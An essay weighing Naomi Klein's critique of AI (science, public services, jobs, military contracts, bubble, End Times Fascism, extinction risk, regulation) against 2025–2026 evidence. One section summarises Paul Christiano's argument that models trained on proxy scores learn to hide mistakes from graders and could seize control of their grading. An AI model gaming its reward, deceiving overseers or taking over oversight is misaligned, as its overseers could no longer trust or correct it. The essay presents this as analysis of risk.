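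Weather forecasting fits her preference better. Google DeepMind's hurricane model is a specialised system, and such models learn from weather records that public agencies spent decades collecting. AFP (2026) reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. An extra day matters a good deal to someone deciding whether to evacuate. Michael Lowry (2026), a hurricane specialist, found in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that through early September the model's predictions of storms' paths beat the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts by up to 30% at five days.

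The view that private ownership of a model keeps its benefits private also fits these cases poorly. Anyone can use a published theorem, and a public agency gives the improved forecast to everyone in the storm's path for free. The company still chooses which problems to work on, though, and could one day charge more for the answers.

Progress is slower in medicine, because a drug has to work in people. Insilico Medicine's rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. It is one of the most advanced drugs for which AI both found the biological target and designed the molecule. In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, 71 patients took rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks. Patients on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more than before, while the placebo group lost about 20. The groups were small and the trial mainly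 tested safety. By the end of 2025, regulators had not approved any drug discovered this way.

The promise to eliminate disease is thus still unfulfilled. But the shortage of approved drugs is weak evidence of what AI can do, because trials take most of a decade and the better tools are a year or two old. If such drugs arrive, Klein's question about ownership will matter more for them than it does for theorems, because patents let a company set the price.

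### Government

Klein's criticism of AI in government has come to focus more on the business of selling it. Her 2023 essay attacked the idea that AI would help governments decide wisely. In the later AI Now interview, she called governments "marks", the targets of a con, who buy poor products because they fear being left behind and because the sellers have built more capacity than there is demand for.

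In October 2023 New York City's mayor, Eric Adams, launched a chatbot, built on Microsoft's software, to answer business owners' questions about city rules. In March 2024 Colin Lecher of The Markup, a news outlet that investigates technology, reported in *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* that the chatbot often got those rules wrong. It said employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and shops could refuse cash, both of which are illegal. When ten of Lecher's colleagues asked whether landlords had to accept tenants with housing vouchers, it wrongly told all ten that they did not.

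Adams admitted the errors but kept the chatbot online as a pilot, with stronger warnings to users. In January 2026 his successor, Zohran Mamdani, faced a large budget gap and announced that he would get rid of the chatbot. He called it unusable and put its cost at about half a million dollars.

The technical reading was correct for this deployment. A system that produces plausible text gave plausible but false legal advice, and the city released it without adequate testing. The chatbot's users were businesses, but its errors could have led to workers losing their tips and tenants losing their homes, and those people would never have seen the conversations. Newer models make fewer such errors, so the next city chatbot may work better, but that doesn't justify buying this one.

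A better case comes from Sweden's public breast screening service. In the MASAI trial, led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI. The software gave every scan a risk score, and two radiologists read the high-risk scans while one read the rest. Screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for ordinary screening, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings.

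Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. Later results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, suggest that the extra cancers detected were not all harmless. Over the following two years, doctors diagnosed 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women between screenings in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI was no worse, and the difference is too small to prove that it was better.

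The Swedish software was trained on mammograms rather than the whole internet, and a doctor still read every scan. It is close to the kind of AI Klein says she wants. But screening is a narrow task with a clear right answer. Neither case involved larger government decisions, such as those on taxes or war, and there is still very little evidence on whether AI would improve them.

### Work

The last promise is that machines will take over drudgery and leave people with more leisure. Klein predicts hardship instead, and her language has grown harsher. In a 2026 conversation with Weekend Reading, she called AI the worst offer she had ever seen capitalism make to the public, because the companies hardly hide their goal of taking people's jobs. The book, as Scott quotes it, describes replacing human labour on the intended scale as "a full-blown revolution".

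The best evidence for Klein's argument concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) studied records from ADP, which runs payroll for millions of Americans. They compared jobs more and less exposed to AI within the same firms, so that a bad year for one company would not distort the result. Since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same jobs held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in jobs where AI mostly replaces tasks rather than assisting with them, and employment was affected much more than pay.

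Other researchers have found little or no effect on the labor market. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared chatbot users with non-users, before and after the tools appeared, and ruled out average effects larger than 1% on pay or hours. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), by Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab, examined how fast Americans were moving between occupations and found no clear disruption nearly three years after ChatGPT's launch.

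These results are less contradictory than they look, because people in their early twenties in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce, and a company that stops hiring juniors doesn't lay anybody off. *Labor market impacts of AI*, by the Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory (2026), reports no systematic rise in unemployment among exposed workers. It does report a fall of about 14% in the rate at which young people start exposed jobs, though this is barely statistically significant. Higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom in the technology industry may also explain part of the decline, since both came at about the same time. But most of these data stop in 2025 or earlier, before agents could finish a day's programming on their own.

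Call centres are an obvious place to look for job losses because chatbots can also answer customers. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026), by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, found that employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who moved on went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Klein predicted this kind of hardship, but a 5.3% fall in almost three years is not a collapse, and AI may not have caused it. The industry in the Philippines says it added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026).

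So far AI has brought neither general hardship nor general leisure. The Danish workers estimated that chatbots saved them about 3% of their working time, or roughly an hour in a 37-hour week. Most spent that time on other tasks, and fewer than one in ten took longer breaks. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that only 3% to 7% of the productivity gain reached workers as higher pay. Denmark has strong unions, so workers elsewhere are unlikely to do much better.

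Some people even work more with AI. For *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye (2026) spent eight months observing an American technology company of about 200 people. Employees who took up AI worked faster, took on tasks colleagues used to do, and let work spread into evenings and lunch breaks, often without being asked. One company is weak evidence, but Wei Jiang and colleagues (2025) found the same tendency in *AI and the Extended Workday*, which used time-use diaries kept by thousands of Americans between 2004 and 2023. People in occupations more exposed to AI worked longer and had less leisure.

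The effect was stronger where companies competed hard for customers and workers had little power to keep the gains. This supports Klein's prediction but complicates her explanation, which blames concentrated wealth. In a competitive market, much of the benefit goes to customers through lower prices, so workers can lose the promised leisure even when no monopolist captures the gains.

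## Corporate power, the risk of catastrophe and Klein's remedies

Competition affects safety as well as wages, because a company that expects its rivals to release a risky product anyway has a reason to release its own first. In 2023, Klein rejected the idea that the technology giants could be trusted not to break the world. She has since given two more reasons to distrust them: their closeness to the US government, and their owners' private plans to survive a disaster they may help cause.

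### Selling to the military

In February 2026 Klein joined the linguist Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, on Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, their podcast about exaggerated claims for AI. The episode, *How the War Department Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI* (2026), was about GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial models to staff of the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), starting with Google's Gemini.

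Klein argued that AI companies have spent enormous sums on data centres without a business model "that makes any sense", and that people "don't even wanna use it to make shopping lists". In her view, the companies are seeking contracts like those of Lockheed Martin and Boeing because governments are steadier customers than consumers. She called this a bailout. She also described the Trump administration as "a merger between big tech and Washington". Emil Michael, the official who praised the platform in the press release, used to be second in command at Uber.

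She also thinks war suits a product that makes mistakes. A driverless car that kills someone in San Francisco causes an outcry, while a war zone offers an "infinite margin of error". Officers who follow a machine's recommendation can blame the machine, and companies whose software helps to choose targets have a reason to want weaker international courts. This is the best part of her argument, and it doesn't depend on the software being bad. A more accurate system might even make the problem worse, because people would check it less. Her claim that models aren't hallucinating less looks less convincing now, given how far OpenAI's hallucination rate fell between two of its models in 2026.

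The bailout theory was weakened 18 days after the recording. On 27 February Donald Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, banned Anthropic from government contracts because it would not allow its product to be used for domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons beyond human control, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*. Anthropic objected only to those two uses, not to all military work, but a company that needs a bailout doesn't usually get into a dispute with the government that would provide it. In November Anthropic held the largest initial public offering on record, and the Associated Press put its value at the end of the first day at roughly $1.75 trillion.

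The known contracts also look too small to rescue an AI company. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That is at most 2% of the $10 billion OpenAI reportedly took in during the third quarter of 2026 alone. Later deals may be bigger, but a rescue would take contracts many times the size of these.

### Demand and the bubble

Klein's remark about shopping lists is wrong as a description of demand in late 2026. Gallup found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue almost tripled from a year earlier, according to The Next Web.

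Her doubts about the business model have held up better. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for the same quarter was $10.9 billion, which implies costs of about $20.9 billion, or $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue, about $50 billion at the end of November, had hardly changed in two months. Customers may not keep paying more, since the share of companies that told McKinsey AI had any effect on their operating profit stayed at 37%.

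In October Klein and her co-author, the writer and filmmaker Astra Taylor, made a version of the argument that doesn't depend on weak demand. In Democracy Now!'s *When the Bubble Bursts* (2026), Taylor criticised the industry's "circular" debt financing, in which suppliers and customers fund each other's purchases, and called the building of data centres frenetic and redundant. She fears a crash like the one in 2008. A popular technology can still ruin its investors. Telephone companies laid far too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s, and many went bankrupt even though internet use kept growing.

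### End times fascism

Klein and Taylor published *End Times Fascism* on 15 September 2026, in time for the US midterm elections. The book grew out of a 2025 Guardian essay in which they accused right-wing leaders and their rich allies of "provoking, planning and seeking to profit off apocalypse" (quoted in CUNY TV's *Naomi Klein & Astra Taylor*, 2025). This accusation goes further than *The Shock Doctrine*, in which the powerful mostly exploited crises.

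The title is Klein and Taylor's name for an alliance of religious, technological and nationalist movements that expect collapse and plan to survive it. Fascists of the last century promised a golden age after the violence, but Klein and Taylor argue that the new ones offer only survival for a chosen few, in heaven, in a bunker, on Mars or behind a fortified border. In an interview with Alvarez (2026), *'They will cause Armageddon unless we stop them'*, Klein calls fascism "capitalism's worst mood" and says it surges when a crisis coincides with a threat from below.

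The bunkers matter to Klein's case against AI's makers because they reduce what the people who decide expect to lose in a disaster. Suppose an executive gains G from pressing ahead and would lose L in a disaster of probability p. He expects to come out ahead if G > pL. If he believes a bunker would spare him nine tenths of the loss, the condition becomes G > 0.1pL, so he will accept ten times the probability of disaster for the same gain. His belief makes him dangerous to everyone else even if the bunker would not protect him.

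This reasoning fits floods, pandemics and perhaps war. It fits superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field) rather poorly, because nobody has explained how a bunker would keep such a system out. On that danger, Taylor argues instead that AI's makers are reckless. In The New Republic's *How Opposing Data Centers Can Save Democracy*, she says that much of the talk about superintelligent machines is "sci-fi", but she believes Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, when they put the chance of annihilation at 20% to 25% and carry on developing it. Amodei's own statement was vaguer than that. He gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly".

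Lee (2026) wrote the harshest review, *Can We Survive Naomi Klein's Depiction of 'End Times Fascism'?*, for the Texas Observer. She finds the book too bleak and unfocused. She thinks the section on AI supports its thesis best, while the one on anti-immigrant movements is less connected to the end times. Her main complaint is that Klein and Taylor fail to tie the different groups back to the state and to Trump, which leaves it unclear what people should resist.

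The book gives a partial answer. *Défaire le fascisme de la fin des temps* (Guillaud, 2026) summarises it as saying that the fight is less against particular people than against the systems that let them accumulate so much power and wealth. The alliance could also break up, since Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon detests Silicon Valley's "psychopaths". That explains why Klein and Taylor don't put Trump at the centre, but a reader who wants to know whom to oppose first could still fairly side with Lee.

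Other critics object to the word "fascism". McManus, in *Boom, Boom, Boom…A Review of Klein and Taylor’s End Times Fascism*, likes the book but lists the term first among its weak points. Klein and Taylor take their definition of classical fascism from the historian Robert Paxton, who describes a mass party of nationalist militants working uneasily with traditional elites. Technology executives have no mass party and look more like Paxton's elites, so the label suits the alliance between militants and elites better than it suits Silicon Valley.

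David Marchese of the New York Times spent most of his interview asking whether the word would alienate people who still need convincing. Pothast (2026), in *The end times will continue (until morale improves)*, treats such objections as a way to avoid the book's argument, and quotes the introduction's claim that many scholars of authoritarianism now take the label for granted. Marchese's question still seems reasonable for a book meant to win over Trump voters.

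### What Klein thinks of extinction

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. In 2023 Klein used a survey of AI researchers about this risk as evidence against the industry. The survey in circulation then was the 2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts, a research group, contacted about 4,300 people who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 (17%) replied.

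One group of respondents put the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity at a median of 5%. Another group, asked about a narrower cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", gave a median of 10%. A narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it. Different people answered each question, so no individual was inconsistent, but the result suggests that the answers are rough impressions. When Katja Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers from six conferences and journals, the medians were again 5% and 10%. A third version, which limited the period to the next 100 years, also had a median of 5%. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

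Klein can use these numbers without believing them. If the people who build AI think it has a one in ten chance of ending or crippling humanity, they are reckless to continue, and if they don't think so, their warnings are advertising. But the respondents were published researchers, many of them at universities, so their answers can't show what the executives believe. Taylor avoids this problem by quoting the executives.

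By 2026 Klein was comparing the forecasts to scripture. Alix Dunn, host of the podcast Computer Says Maybe, asked her about the competing fantasies that AI will solve everything and that it will kill everyone. Klein replied that both are part of the story in the Book of Revelation, where a cataclysm kills multitudes and the chosen inherit a shining city. In September she told The Intercept that Sam Altman was telling this story too when he talked of summoning a "digital god", and that the story teaches people "to not fear what we should fear".

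A forecast can be right even if it resembles scripture. Nuclear war looks much like Revelation, and Klein fears it. On the podcast with Bender and Hanna, she mentioned the Doomsday Clock, the expiry of the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear weapons, and the spread of AI through the armed forces of nuclear powers. So her reason for treating rogue AI differently must be a judgement about the machines, which she keeps calling "glitchy".

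When Klein and Taylor appeared on Democracy Now! on 15 September, the programme opened with Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher who had warned that AI's own developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before 2030 (quoted in Goodman, 2026, *Modern-Day Fascism Isn’t a Rerun*). Klein offered her own theory on the show. In a Substack note the next day, Klein (2026) wrote that AI companies really had unleashed a killer monster and lost control of it, but that "the monster is human" and is the president of the United States.

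All of these statements are compatible with AI causing a catastrophe. Klein expects one to come from faulty systems in the hands of dangerous people. She doubts that the machines are capable enough to be dangerous on their own, but mostly sets that possibility aside without arguing against it.

### The case for loss of control

Other people think the makers could lose control of their machines. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent modern neural networks, said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to control it. Forbes Australia reported both remarks.

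Christiano worries that developers train models by rewarding outputs that score well, when the score is only a stand-in for what they want, such as honest help. A model can learn to score well in other ways, such as hiding a mistake from whoever grades the work. People can catch some of this as long as they understand the work. If systems become much faster and more skilful than their overseers, the overseers will miss more of it, and a system that has learned to secure high scores could get the highest ones by taking control of the grading.

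This argument doesn't depend on who owns the company. A university or a government ministry that trained a model in the same way would have the same problem, and a wealth tax wouldn't fix it. The early steps are based on behaviour that researchers can observe in today's models, but the last step is an inference, and Christiano's figure of three years is his own judgement.

The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Klein said on the podcast that the people who build these systems don't understand how they reach their outputs, which is also one of safety researchers' main worries. Both sides think that racing makes everything worse and that a few companies have too much power. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres (2026) combines the two complaints, accusing AI companies of "unilaterally deploying extremely dangerous technologies" without the public's consent.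 Klein also used "unilaterally" to describe the taking of human knowledge.

Klein fears the harm AI does when it is incompetent, while Christiano fears what it could do when it is competent, so progress tends to reduce the first danger and increase the second. The mathematical proofs of 2026 make Klein's theory look incomplete, because it relies on AI tools being "glitchy". Her joke about the president leaves out another difference: Congress can impeach and remove a president, whose term ends in any case.

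The American left has quarrelled over whether to take up existential risk at all, including over a panel on the subject held by Senator Bernie Sanders. Merchant (2026) argues in *How the stories about all-powerful AI are swallowing the world* that the extinction story leaves Anthropic and OpenAI "poised for maximal profit". Hedges (2026) says in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* that the greatest risk is the "military-contracting capitalists" behind the technology, a view close to Klein's. But in *Trump Is Trusting Tech Companies to Self-Police AI. What Could Go Wrong?*, published in The Nation, Abramsky (2026) faults Trump for ignoring warnings from inside the industry.

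Merchant is probably right that fear can sell a product, because a machine that might end the world sounds powerful. But a warning can be correct even if it helps a company's share price. That fear can sell a product is also a poor reason to dismiss Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely, or Coxon, who no longer works for the company whose product he would be advertising.

### The remedies

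Klein and Taylor put most of their hope in local resistance to data centres. Residents have some leverage because a data centre needs land, power, water and usually a council's permission. In the New Republic interview, Taylor described councils bound by secrecy agreements and billion-dollar projects that create 30 to 100 permanent jobs. She belongs to a chat group of organisers from 45 states. Seattle, a centre of the technology industry, has declared a moratorium.

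Critics told her that this was "whack-a-mole", since a company turned away by one county can build in the next. Taylor and the environmental organiser Saul Levin answered that the sites bring together neighbours who vote differently. That is a good reason to organise, but it doesn't show that the protests can slow AI down. The national moratorium the book proposes would slow it down, at least until companies moved abroad.

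The moratorium is part of a larger programme that Klein and Taylor call disarmament, meaning the breaking up of concentrations of weapons, technology and wealth together. White (2026), in *End Times Fascism*, lists its other parts: a cap on wealth, modelled on Franklin Roosevelt's proposed maximum income; international agreements against AI proliferation; and "digital sovereignty", or less dependence on foreign technology companies. Klein also proposes a more modest measure, labelling AI-generated work.

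In October 2026 Klein spoke at the People's AI Assembly alongside Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, and Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission. She described resistance to AI as "resistance to oligarch power". If the AI bubble bursts, she and Taylor want people to demand rebuilt public services, as they did during the New Deal. Taylor argues that patients with excellent health care have less need of an AI doctor. This plan would reverse the shock doctrine by using a crisis to expand the state. It is a gamble, because the crash may not come, and after the last big one governments rescued the banks first.

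Taylor is wary of Sanders's proposal for a public fund that would own part of the AI companies, because it could leave Americans holding "a toxic asset". She insists that nobody can separate the technology from its economics. The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks reformers should separate the two. In *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, Schneier (2026) proposes taxing profits, enforcing antitrust law and making companies pay the energy and environmental costs of AI, and notes that none of these reforms is specific to AI. His reforms are easier to pass one law at a time, but neither programme includes much on how to test whether a model is safe.

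Existing rules for the most powerful models have the opposite gap. The table summarises the main American rules, as reported by Reuters, The Paypers and the law firm Morrison Foerster.

| Measure | Status | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary; six companies | Internal safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December 2026 |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days |
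| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours, for developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar to California's, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |

These measures let private companies go on building the systems but require them to explain and check what they do. None of them limits anyone's wealth, protects a job or stops a data centre. The penalties are also small. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is about 13 minutes of OpenAI's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Klein would have good reason to call this inadequate, but independent audits and protection for whistleblowers would also help her cause, since much of her evidence about the industry comes from disclosures by insiders.

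Klein's programme comes closest to the safety researchers' in its call for agreements against the proliferation of AI, which could slow the race whichever danger is the real one. These agreements are also the least developed part of the book. White thinks binding international commitments are "where the real challenge lies" and wishes that Klein and Taylor had said more about them. A week after the book came out, Trump told the United Nations that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI.
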